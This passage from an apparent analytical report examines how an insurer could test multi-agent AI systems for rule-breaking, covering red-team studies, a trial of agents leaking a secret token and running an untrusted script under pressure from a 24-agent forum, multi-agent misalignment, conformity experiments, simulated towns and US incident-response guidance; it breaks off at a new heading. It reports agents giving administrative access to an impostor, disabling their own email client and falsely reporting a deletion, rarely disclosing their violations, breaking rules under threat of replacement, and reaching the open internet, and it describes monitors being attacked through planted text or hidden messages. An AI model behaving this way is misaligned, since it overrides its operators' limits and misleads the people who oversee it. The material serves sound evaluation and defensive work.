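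Counting attempts carefully would only partly solve the problem. A researcher who meets a refusal usually tries something else in the same conversation, and it isn't clear whether that counts as one attempt or several. The researchers also rightly looked for weak points, so their successes don't represent what ordinary users would encounter. The study also doesn't show which model is safer. Ash appears in five of the eight cases that the report classes as harmful, but that could be because Ash's model, Kimi K2.5, is weaker or because people spent more time attacking Ash.

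A single case can refute an exact claim. Suppose Chris had claimed that Ash never gives administrative access to anyone else. The impostor's success would have refuted this, and no number of later refusals by the same system could have made it true. The case is much weaker evidence about a risk claim, such as the claim that fewer than 1% of impostors succeed.

Exploration also finds failures that nobody would have thought to include in a fixed test. A researcher asked Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its own email client, which the researchers hadn't planned for.

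### AE Studio's controlled trial

AE Studio built a repeatable scenario around a worry from the Hugging Face incident, that agents will break rules to get help from other agents. TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* reports the main results. Each of nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service and was instructed not to share a secret token. The solution was on a forum with 24 other agents, but to get it, an agent first had to post its token and run a setup script from an untrusted source.

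HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* adds details about the models and about a separate test in which nobody mentioned the forum to the agents. These details need some caution because HeadTopics is a news aggregator, but a social media post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI Agents Security Risk* (2026) gives the same figures for the separate test.

| Condition | Runs | Posted the token | Ran the script |
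|---|---|---|---|
| Forum with 24 other agents | 181 | 15% | 24% |
| Ordinary forum | not given | 2% | 0% |
| Threat of replacement after failure | not given | not given | 34% |
| No such threat | not given | not given | 19% |
| Forum that nobody mentioned | 49 | 3 runs (6%) | 5 runs (10%) |

The threat was a message telling the agent that this was its last attempt and that another agent would replace it if it failed. In the 49 runs where nobody mentioned the forum, 80% of agents opened it and 59% signed up.

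The token leaked in 15% of the 181 trials, or about 27, with a 95% Wilson interval of 10.5% to 20.8%. Agents ran the script in 24%, or about 43, with an interval of 18.1% to 30.5%. Neither account gives the number of trials on ordinary forums, but a leak rate that rounds to 2% requires at least 41 trials, with one leak among them. Even if the control group was that small, finding no scripts run in 41 trials puts the upper bound at about 7%, far below the swarm's lower bound of 18.1%. The difference for the script is therefore hard to attribute to chance. The difference for the token is less certain, because one leak in 41 trials has an interval that reaches 12.6% and overlaps with the swarm's.

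A bigger uncertainty is what caused the difference, because neither account makes clear whether the ordinary forum also included the demand for the token and the script. If it didn't, the trial compares agents that were asked for a secret with agents that weren't, and the 24 other agents may have had very little effect. A third version, with the same demand in an ordinary notice, would separate the effect of the request from the effect of the group.

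Staged trials may also be unrealistic. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports criticism of a University of California, Berkeley study in which models protected other models from failing an assessment. Critics argued that the result might reflect how the researchers had built the experiment, and that the models might have recognised that it was a simulation. An agent at AE Studio could likewise have guessed that its "secret" token protected nothing.

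### Why the published counts don't match

TechRadar also reports that 43 agents leaked the token and that agents ran the script 117 times. The percentages for the 181 swarm trials imply only about 27 leaks and 43 script runs, and the 49 trials without any mention of the forum add 3 leaks and 5 script runs. That leaves about 13 leaks and 69 script runs unexplained.

Some of the 43 may come from the tests of the replacement threat, if those were separate from the 181 trials, or the count may include agents that ran the script more than once. AE Studio's home page links to the press coverage without giving figures, and the published accounts don't give the total number of runs. Dividing 43 by 181 to get 24% is therefore not a valid way to calculate the leak rate. The published rate for those 181 trials is 15%.

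### One model's clean record

GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model, refused every request from the swarm in all 50 of its trials, but its true compliance rate could still be as high as about 6%.

The record is still good evidence that this model resists better than the group as a whole. An agent that gave in 15% of the time would get through 50 trials without giving in only about 0.03% of the time (0.85⁵⁰). But an agent that gave in 3% of the time would do so about 22% of the time, and a company could easily mistake it for one that never gives in.

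The overall 15% depends heavily on which models AE Studio chose. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, accounted for much of the leaked material. If the 50 clean trials were part of the 181, the other models together leaked in about 21% of theirs. Two of those models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, don't have complete scores because, according to HeadTopics, their providers' content filters cut the trials short. When a filter stops a trial, it protects the token in that trial, but the tester can't measure how the agent would have behaved.

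Although TechRadar's article links leaks to cheap models, price is a weak explanation, since GLM-5.3 costs $1.40 per million input tokens and GPT-6.1-Sol costs $2. Diogo de Lucena, AE Studio's chief scientist, puts more emphasis on open weights, which let anyone download and alter a model, and argues that open-weight models will always be harder to control. The trial covered only nine models from six developers, so it can't separate the effect of open weights from the models' other differences.

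### What agents report about their own actions

In the AE Studio trial, very few agents that broke a rule disclosed it unprompted, but most admitted it when asked. This matters to any insurer hoping that agents will report their own violations. Both percentages are shares of the leaks and script runs themselves, so they don't depend on the missing total.

| Action | Times it happened | Volunteered | Admitted when asked |
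|---|---|---|---|
| Posted the token | 43 | 8 (19%) | 43 (100%) |
| Ran the script | 117 | 15 (13%) | 109 (93%) |

A final report that mentions no problems is therefore very weak evidence that there were none. Asking agents directly takes little effort and worked well here, although they failed to admit 8 of the 117 script runs. But the testers knew exactly what to ask about, and the published figures don't show how often an agent that had kept its token would have confessed to leaking it. The rate of false confessions needs checking because Ash apologised readily when researchers accused it of things, and a confession from an agent that always agrees with its accuser is little evidence of a leak.

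Reports of completed work can be false even when nobody is asking about a violation. After Ash disabled its email client, it claimed to have deleted the researcher's secret, but Chris found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash later described the episode in a public post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for accessing and deleting confidential information, repeating Ash's false claim that the secret was gone.

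Agents' explanations for their actions are weaker still. Across more than 400 violations in Check Point's experiment, all after at least one teammate had changed its position, the agent never cited a teammate as a reason. It gave no explanation in about 90% of cases, and in the rest it cited an unverified message claiming that someone had lifted the restriction. Only the comparison between conditions revealed the teammates' influence, so an investigator who read a single run would have missed it or blamed the wrong message.

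The insurer should therefore decide whether a run passed by checking the payment service and the mail server, and treat the agent's report of what it did as a lead to follow up. To investigate causes, the insurer also needs a record of every message the agent read before it acted, including messages from other agents.

### Using exploration and controlled trials together

The two designs fit together well, because exploration produces the scenarios that a controlled trial needs. For the insurer, a combined programme could run as follows:

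1. **Explore.** Claims staff, fraud investigators and outside testers spend two weeks in the sandbox trying to talk the agents into breaking rules. The software records every conversation, including the failures.
2. **Turn each failure into a pair of scenarios.** The two versions differ in one respect. In one, the claims manager asks the payment agent to release a delayed payment. In the other, the same request comes from a stranger using the manager's display name. An agent that refuses everyone would pass the second and fail the first.
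3. **Fix the number of runs in advance.** Each run starts with a fresh copy of the agent and no contact with other runs, and a program assigns the versions at random.
4. **Repair the system and repeat the trial.** The best repairs are outside the model, such as a payment service that checks the manager's token.
5. **Explore again.** The testers learn how the repair works and get another two weeks to defeat it.

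The number of runs in step 3 depends on how small a difference the insurer needs to detect. A standard approximation for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number needed for each version:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The insurer needs about 70 runs of each version to tell a 15% leak rate from 2%, as in the AE Studio trial, and about 1,140 runs of each to tell 4% from 2%.

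Controlled trials of rare failures are therefore expensive, and the insurer can't afford one for every odd conversation from the first two weeks. It should begin with the failures that could move money or expose customer files. If software can prevent a failure outright, such as a payment without a valid token, the insurer can test the software instead of running a trial.

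## What changes when agents work in groups without an attacker

The insurer's third claim is that its agents behave no worse together than separate tests of each one predict. To check this, the insurer needs to compare the group's failure rate with the rate it would expect if the agents did not affect one another. Agents influenced each other in both the AE Studio trial and the OpenAI runs, but neither provides that expected rate.

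### Measuring an interaction effect

Suppose a task fails if any one agent fails. If the members of a group fail at rates f₁, f₂, … fₙ when tested alone, and their failures are independent, the interaction effect is

I = F − [1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)]

where F is the group's measured failure rate. Five agents that each fail 2% of the time should together fail 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% of the time. If the group actually fails 24% of the time, 14.4 percentage points are left to explain.

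The expected failure rate depends on how the group combines its members' work. If the five agents vote, the group fails only when at least three are wrong, which would happen about 0.008% of the time if their errors were independent. A measured failure rate of 1% would be excellent for a group that needs every agent to succeed, but it would be more than a hundred times the expected rate for a group that votes.

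Monoculture can therefore make a group fail less or more often than expected. If all five agents fail on exactly the same 2% of cases, the group fails 2% of the time, whether it votes or needs every agent to succeed. When every agent must succeed, this is lower than the 9.6% expected from independent failures, but a group that votes is no more reliable than a single agent.

Small tests make the estimate unreliable. If 24 of 100 group runs fail, the 95% Wilson interval for the group's failure rate is 16.7% to 33.2%. Each member's rate is also uncertain, since two failures in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate as high as 7%. A group of five agents with that rate would fail about 30% of the time even without interaction. Five separate tests are unlikely to all underestimate the rate by that much, but an insurer might well test one agent and assume that its four copies have the same failure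 rate.

The comparison is fair only if four things stay the same:

- **Model.** The agents run on the same version of the same model, alone and in the group.
- **Task.** They work on the same cases, and the tester scores them in the same way.
- **Information.** An agent working alone can see every document that the group can see.
- **Total computation.** Five agents usually produce more text than one. A single agent with five times the budget could check its own work, so a team that uses more computation may do better for that reason alone.

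Most published experiments compare a team with one agent that does the whole job. The difference in results combines the effect of splitting the job with the effect of the agents' influence on one another. An insurer can use that difference to decide between three agents and one, but it isn't the interaction effect in the formula.

### How team structure changes the error rate

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, with the same tools and prompts and a matched budget of reasoning tokens. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

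| Structure | How it works | Average success | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | does the whole task | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | agents work apart, and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | agents debate until they agree | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | a coordinator assigns the work and checks it | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
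| Hybrid | a coordinator, plus direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The trace-level factor in the last column uses the text the agents produce to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. It is easy to misread as a ratio of task failures. Independent teams did not fail 17 times as often as a single agent, which would be impossible because the single agent already failed 53.4% of the time. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of actual task failures at about 1.1 to 1.3, and the average success rates imply slightly lower ratios, shown in the fourth column. The trace-level factor also didn't help predict success once their statistical model included the other measures of coordination.

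The type of task mattered much more than these averages suggest. On financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because different agents could read the news, company filings and operating data at the same time. On a planning benchmark set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and independent teams scored 17.0% compared with the single agent's 56.8%. A single agent could make an item in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. A centralised team split this work among three agents: one looked up the recipe, one checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and one did the crafting. Because the budget was fixed, the extra messages left less of it for reasoning. Across all benchmarks and team structures, the average change from using a team was −0.3%.

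Kim and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule matched 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on software and command-line tasks. It has exceptions, such as office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time and debating teams 66.4%. The statistical evidence for the rule also weakens when the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same benchmark. The insurer's agents each succeed on about 98% of cases, so this study gives the insurer little reason to expect more agents to improve accuracy.

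An independent replication would have to measure errors again at matched computation. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) addresses a related question but measures token use. Teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. Kim and colleagues estimate that, with a fixed total budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four. The two results don't conflict, because the first is about token use and the second is about the quality of the work.

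Some of the original patterns have weakened with more data. On four benchmarks, coordination overhead rose clearly with the number of tools an agent had to handle, but the effect was no longer statistically significant across all six benchmarks.

### Anthropic's teams were better at business and worse at following rules

A team of agents can complete more of its tasks than a single agent and still behave worse. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 tasks. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main results are for the company's Claude Opus 4.1 model.

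In ten tasks, a consultancy had to write a business proposal. Each task was based on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. In one, a bank wanted to earn more from lending and noted that its most profitable borrowers were often poorer households that kept refinancing. The agents had roles such as research director or cost analyst and emailed one another. One of them wrote the final proposal.

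The other two tasks were for a software team with a project manager and several coders. One was to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more views. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

The software's scores came from running the code. Seven language models graded the proposals from 1 to 7 on business value and on ethics, defined as agreement with the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. The trade-off between the two scores was partly built into the grading, because the business graders were told to mark down a proposal that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one.

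On the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on ethics. Some of that gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals scored close to the maximum. Among proposals that did what the client asked, the gap was still 2.27 points, or 1.59 standard deviations.

Human raters also judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38. The gap was 0.87 standard deviations, half the 1.74 in the language models' ratings of the same proposals. The direction of the result therefore looks reliable, but its size is less certain, especially because only one person rated each proposal.

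The gap also depends heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, and converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Team's ethics score minus single agent's, Opus 4.1 | Same, Opus 4.5 | Team's business score minus single agent's, Opus 4.1 | Same, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
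| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

With the newer model, the ethics gap between the single agent and the team almost disappeared in two of the three settings, and so did most of the team's business advantage. On news recommendation, both the single agent and the team behaved better than before, but the gap stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4's gap was about as large as Opus 4.1's. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send correctly formatted emails.

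Shen and colleagues don't report matching total computation between the teams and the single agents, though they gave the single coding agent more rounds of work and asked the single consultant to imagine a discussion among the team's roles. Extra rounds of work by the teams could still explain part of their business advantage. They could even explain part of the ethics gap, because each round of editing is another chance to turn one agent's refusal into a proposal.

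The transcripts suggest how a team can overlook a rule that every member would follow alone. In one news run, an agent promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the most misleading articles first. False stories filled 88% of the top 50 places, compared with 20% in a single agent's version. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow roles ignored the concerns and stopped including the objectors in their emails.

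Changing the organisation chart made little difference across 90 sampled teams of 3 to 16 agents. Shen and colleagues also mention experiments in which simple review steps failed to close the gap, but give no results for them.

### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

A group of agents can also settle on a shared choice without being asked to. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) randomly assigned each agent in a group one of two arbitrary options. They then picked one agent at a time, showed it every other agent's current choice, and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward and no instruction to agree.

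Most models tended to follow the majority. Let m be the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second. The probability that an agent picks the first option is then close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. It measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose a group is split 60 to 40, so that m = 0.2. An agent chooses at random if β = 0, joins the majority about 60% of the time if β = 1, and does so about 80% of the time if β = 3.5.

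The same equation describes how atoms in a magnet line up, and physicists already know how it behaves. Below β = 1, no lasting majority forms. A group of N agents can all agree within a reasonable time only if β exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. For most models β eventually falls as the group grows, so each has a group size beyond which it rarely reaches consensus. This limit was estimated at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hadn't reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested.

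The evidence is thinnest for groups of 1,000 agents, the size that made the headlines. In the April 2025 version of the paper, the time GPT-4 Turbo agents needed to reach agreement is based on five runs at most group sizes, three at 500 agents and only one at 1,000.

These are old models, and the mathematics may still hold even if the particular limits change. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) proposes that the limits arise because agents reading a long list have trouble noticing a slight majority, though they recognise a large one at any group size. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major drop in performance when they asked models simply to count long lists, so this explanation needs more testing.

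Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reports that the study was published in *Science Advances* in August 2026 and quotes De Marzo's own caution that it doesn't show agents working together on complex tasks. The task also had no correct answer, so agreement couldn't be a mistake. The experiment shows that agents can conform without any incentive to do so, but the insurer can't get a failure rate from it.

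A follow-up used questions on which the models already leaned one way. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions and added a term h for the model's own preference:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

If β is large enough and h small enough, a group can get stuck on the option its members would not otherwise favour. On one contested political question, 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B always moved towards the same answer when they started evenly split. When 45 of the 50 started on the other side, almost every run ended on that side. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the group always returned to its preferred answer. Gemma groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30% for ChatGPT.

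The follow-up calls these stuck groups "misaligned", meaning only that they hold the opposite view from the one they would reach from an even start, whether or not that view is harmful. According to the abstract, small numbers of stubborn agents can also tip a group permanently, but the main example adds 35 of them to a group of 50.

Agreement also depends on which agents can see each other's choices. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents saw only their neighbours' choices and had different incentives. In one network, ChatGPT agents followed the majority well but reached full agreement on only 18 of 30 occasions. Groups can stop short of full agreement when most agents already agree with their neighbours. An insurer can use this by limiting which agents see one another's answers.

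### Five simulated towns

The most dramatic group result of 2026 is also among the weakest as evidence. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe five simulated towns that their company, Emergence AI, ran for up to 15 days. Each town had a town hall for voting and ten agents with jobs, memories and more than 120 tools. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth ran on a mixture of models.

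All ten agents survived in the town running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recorded no crimes, according to Gizmodo. IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days* reports that the town running on Grok 4.1 Fast recorded 183 crimes and that all its agents died within 96 hours. A blog, alphai.cz (2026), read the other totals off Emergence AI's chart: 683 crimes for Gemini 3 Flash, 2 for GPT-5-mini, and 352 for the mixed town, where seven agents died.

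*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) appeared under a headline that called Claude the safest. The design can't support a ranking because each condition had only one town. Ten agents who live together for two weeks are one trial, for the same reason that OpenAI's connected runs weren't separate trials. If two models were identical and each one's town had a 50% chance of collapsing, one town would still collapse and the other survive half the time.

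The totals also cover different lengths of time. Grok's town had 183 crimes in four days and Gemini's had 683 in 15, or about 46 a day in each. Gemini's town looks nearly four times as lawless if only the totals are compared, although Grok's looks much worse on survival alone.

Agents behaved differently in the mixed town than agents running on the same model did in a town of their own, which is the finding closest to an interaction effect. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on its neighbours. This is plausible and fits the conformity experiments. But the single mixed town had ten agents, so it could have held only a few from each model, and nobody knows how much two mixed towns with the same setup would differ.

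The setting is also artificial and gave agents unusual opportunities and pressures. Agents had tools for punching and intimidating each other, and they gradually lost abilities if they ran short of resources. The live weather and news in the towns would make an exact repeat difficult, although the company says it can switch these off. The account comes from the company that built the platform, but it has released its prompts, logs and settings, so others could run each town 20 times and check whether the differences hold.

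### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

If the insurer's group fails 24% of the time instead of 9.6%, it needs to know why before it can fix the problem. The studies point to four candidate mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What would happen at the insurer | What the tester changes | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | An agent that read the invoice correctly changes its answer to match the others | The number of other agents giving a wrong answer, with the evidence unchanged | More agents switch as the wrong majority grows |
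| Error passed on as fact | The payment agent treats the intake agent's misreading as established | Whether the message includes the original invoice and marks the amount as unchecked | More agents catch the error when they can see the source |
| Divided responsibility | Each agent leaves checking to another | Whether an agent believes that someone else will check the case after it | Agents miss more errors when they expect a later check |
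| Shared model weaknesses | All the agents misread the same kind of invoice | Whether the agents run on one model or on several of similar ability, with no contact between them | Agents on one model make the same mistakes more often |

Conformity or shared weaknesses can lead every agent in a group to give the same wrong answer. Testing the agents without any contact between them helps distinguish the two causes. Mistakes they still share aren't caused by conformity, while mistakes they share only when they can see one another's answers can't be explained by shared weaknesses alone.

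It is harder to distinguish conformity from an error passed on as fact. In an example from *Exploring Collaboration Mechanisms for LLM Agents* (2023), two agents with wrong answers and explanations persuaded a third to join them. The third agent may have followed the majority or believed the explanations. A tester could show it the same wrong explanation once from one agent and once from four. If the number of agents makes no difference, the explanation probably persuaded it. Check Point's experiment on finance agents came closer to isolating the effect of numbers, because violations rose as more teammates changed position.

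Divided responsibility is the explanation with the weakest support. Shen and colleagues suggest that reviewers relaxed because they assumed someone else was handling ethics, and in several runs a reviewer approved work after running only the existing tests. But those reviewers saw only part of the task, so they may have lacked the information to object. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to give every reviewer the full task and change only the sentence about a later check.

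There is also little direct evidence on shared weaknesses. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed-model teams on a web-browsing benchmark. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, and debating mixed teams scored 2 points higher. Mixing models also changed how capable the team was, which is why the table specifies models of similar ability. The insurer needs to know how often two agents fail on the same case, compared with the product of their separate failure rates.

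Each comparison takes many runs. By the formula for comparing two rates, distinguishing 24% from 9.6% takes about 100 runs of each version, and distinguishing 12% from 9.6% takes about 2,600. The mechanisms may also reinforce one another, since an error that reaches four agents as fact creates a majority for the fifth to follow, so the tester should change the conditions separately and then in pairs.

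### When a group does better

Interaction can also reduce errors. In the scaling study, teams whose members checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer on financial analysis, where numbers are easy to verify. Independent teams, which had no such checks, made 4.6% more than a single agent. A coordinator was especially good at catching forgotten context. The rate of these omissions was 8.3% in centralised teams and 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents.

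If cross-checking reduced each of the five agents' errors by the same 22.7%, the expected failure rate for the group would fall from 9.6% to about 7.5%. This is only an illustration, because Kim and colleagues measured that reduction on much harder tasks. Their centralised teams made fewer factual errors than single agents but completed no more tasks overall, probably because checking used up part of a fixed computing budget. An insurer with more computation available may do better.

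More checking doesn't always help. Hybrid teams, which combined a coordinator with direct messages between members, had a coordination failure rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for teams with only a coordinator. The hybrid teams also accumulated more numerical errors than single agents, as members passed rounding mistakes to each other.

The insurer could have a second agent read each invoice without seeing the first agent's answer, and hold the payment if the two amounts differ. The check misses only invoices that both agents misread in the same way, so the insurer should measure how often that happens before it relies on the second reading.

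## What governments ask testers to show

To measure an interaction effect, the insurer has to run each of its agents alone, run them together and compare the results. It can do this because it controls all three agents. If a plumbing company's own agent sent in the invoices, the insurer couldn't read that agent's instructions, reset it or run it alone 100 times.

Reid and colleagues built their August 2026 report for Australia's industry department around this loss of control. They sort deployments into three tiers, according to how much common governance the interacting agents are sure to share:

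- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change any part of the system.
- Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. None of them controls the others' agents, and their interests may conflict.
- In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure and no authority governs the whole.

With each tier, more of the controls move from the deploying organisation to shared agreements and public infrastructure. The framework is meant to help organisations work out which controls they have and imposes no requirements. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and according to the disclaimer on the department's edition, publication doesn't commit the government to anything.

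### The claims process in each tier

The insurer's claims process is in the first tier. The insurer, or a red team it hires, can test the whole process. The tester can deliberately make the records agent's database fail, try to expand a token's permissions, read every trace and replace one agent with another. The insurer still needs some outside evidence. If it rents its language model, only the developer knows how the model was trained and whether the developer has changed it since the last test.

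Suppose the insurer then joins a claims platform with 49 other companies, including builders and plumbers. The plumber's agent now submits the invoice and answers the intake agent's questions, which moves the process to the second tier. The insurer can test its own agents against an imitation of the plumber's agent, but it has to guess how the real one behaves. It also has to allow for the plumber's interest in a larger invoice.

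The plumber has to supply the missing evidence, usually as an attestation, which is a signed statement in which someone vouches for a fact that the reader can't check directly. The plumber might attest that its agent runs on a particular model version, can't change an invoice after a person has approved it, and passed the platform's tests on 3 May. The insurer would learn almost nothing from "Our agent is secure", so a useful attestation identifies the exact system, the tests, the number of runs and the date after which nobody should rely on it.

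The signature shows who made the statement, but not that it is true. An attestation from an independent tester is therefore stronger evidence than one from the plumber. Reid and colleagues leave out failures in which people break the agreed rules, so their analysis doesn't cover a company that knowingly signs a false attestation. An insurer would have to deal with that through contracts and spot checks.

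The platform's operator is in the best position to test the agents together, because it can require every member to supply a test copy of its agent as a condition of joining. If fifty companies have one agent each, there are 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 pairs to test. Each pair needs 300 runs without a failure to bring the upper bound on its failure rate down to 1%, so the operator needs 367,500 runs in total. Whenever one member changes its agent, 49 pairs need testing again, which takes another 14,700 runs. Testing in pairs would also miss any failure that requires three agents.

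In the third tier, customers' personal assistants file claims over the internet. The insurer doesn't know who built them or what instructions they have, and their owners have agreed to no common rules beyond the law. The insurer may have nobody to ask for an attestation, and no reason to trust one from a stranger. It can still test its own side by sending its intake agent every kind of message it can think of and checking that the payment limits hold. Reid and colleagues consider two settings for open environments, and the one that locks down what an agent may do suits an insurer well.

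Such tests wouldn't detect a problem that appears only across many agents. If a popular assistant started describing every leak as a burst pipe because burst-pipe claims succeed more often, thousands of customers could file misleading claims in the same week. Each claim might look normal. The insurer would need reports from other insurers, or from the assistant's developer, to recognise the pattern early.

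Applied to the insurer's tests, the three tiers look roughly like this:

| Tier | What the insurer can test | Who can test the agents together | Evidence from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs all the agents | All three agents, their tokens and their traces | The insurer | The model developer's test results and notice of changes |
| Several organisations share rules | Its own agents, against imitations of the others | The platform's operator, using copies from the members | Members' attestations and the platform's logs |
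| Nobody governs the whole | Its own agents and limits, against messages from anyone | Nobody, for the whole population | Proof of identity where it exists, and reports of incidents elsewhere |

### Gaps in multi-agent evaluation

Reid and colleagues say their own controls depend on filling gaps in method, including gaps in multi-agent evaluation and in standards for agent identity. They also find gaps in the evidence about how groups of agents fail.

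According to Reid and colleagues, researchers often disagree about how to describe a single agent's failures or measure how often they happen. This disagreement adds uncertainty to any estimate of an interaction effect.

Scoring is another obstacle. Reid and colleagues point out that agents work best in software engineering, where a program can check the result, and struggle more in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to judge it. In claims handling, a program can check whether a payment exceeded $2,000, but someone who knows insurance has to decide whether the policy covered the damage. At ten minutes a case, scoring 300 runs by hand takes 50 hours, and the insurer would need to do that both for the agents working alone and for the group.

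Reid and colleagues also warn that some oversight techniques depend on properties of today's models that may not last. A monitor that reads agents' messages works only while people or programs can understand them. Reid and colleagues say it could fail if agents hide information in ordinary-looking text, or if their messages gradually become unreadable to humans. The insurer should therefore repeat its monitoring tests whenever it changes models, even if every payment is still correct.

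### Ten practices from three US agencies

The US government has concentrated on one part of the problem, agents that go outside their boundaries during training or testing. NIST, the National Security Agency and the US infrastructure cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) on 16 October, after the summer's incidents. Its ten practices are all voluntary. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the most detailed federal guidance on securing sandboxes for AI tests.

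The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write "AI". ExecutiveGov reports that a recent executive order requires executive agencies to use the term in official communications and non-statutory documents. Using it doesn't mean that the agencies consider today's agents more intelligent than people.

NIST, NSA and CISA define the central term, "SI control incident", as one or more agents taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or safeguards. Those limits may define the task or preserve human oversight, and they can be implicit. Including implicit limits is sensible, because AISI's agents went onto the open internet in July when nobody had specifically told them not to. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't.

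The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source of the problem, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's systems causes both, while one that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident.

The practices follow an incident from preparation to public reporting. The National Law Review summarises all ten:

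| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational readiness | Give agents only the access they need; hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Watch the model, harness, computer and network; keep logs out of the agents' reach |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Keep rejected tool calls as well as completed ones; pause similar agents |
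| Recover | 7. Containment before restart | Rebuild from verified copies of the software |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Give victims' security staff timelines and transcripts |

Much of this is ordinary security advice. In the parts that matter most for assurance, governments ask developers to show that their safeguards work.

#### Testing the safeguards first

The agencies say developers should red-team their controls, using both people and AI systems, before relying on them. They would let AI systems do this only where an action outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems. They also tell developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Anthropic's tests had relied mainly on one layer of defence, but a developer following this advice would assume that any single layer might be misconfigured.

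Monitors need the same testing. Many are language models, and the agencies warn that the output a monitor reads may contain an attack on it. The insurer could test whether the monitor resists such an attack by planting text in an agent's trace that tells it to ignore the next payment.

#### Canaries

A canary is a decoy that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, such as a false password or customer file. If an agent uses it, the agent has probably gone somewhere it shouldn't. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists canaries among the agencies' suggested ways to detect agents that have gained access outside their intended bounds. The insurer could put false bank credentials on the live side of its sandbox barrier. Any attempt to use them would raise an alarm, even if the insurer didn't know which connection the agent had come through.

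Canaries rarely give false alarms, but an untouched canary is weak evidence of containment. If an escaped agent has an independent 10% chance of touching each canary, it will touch at least one of 20 about 88% of the time. The insurer doesn't know the real chance, and an agent that recognises decoys will avoid all of them. The insurer can get a rough estimate by placing test agents in an imitation of the live systems outside the barrier and counting how many touch a canary.

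#### Independent evaluators

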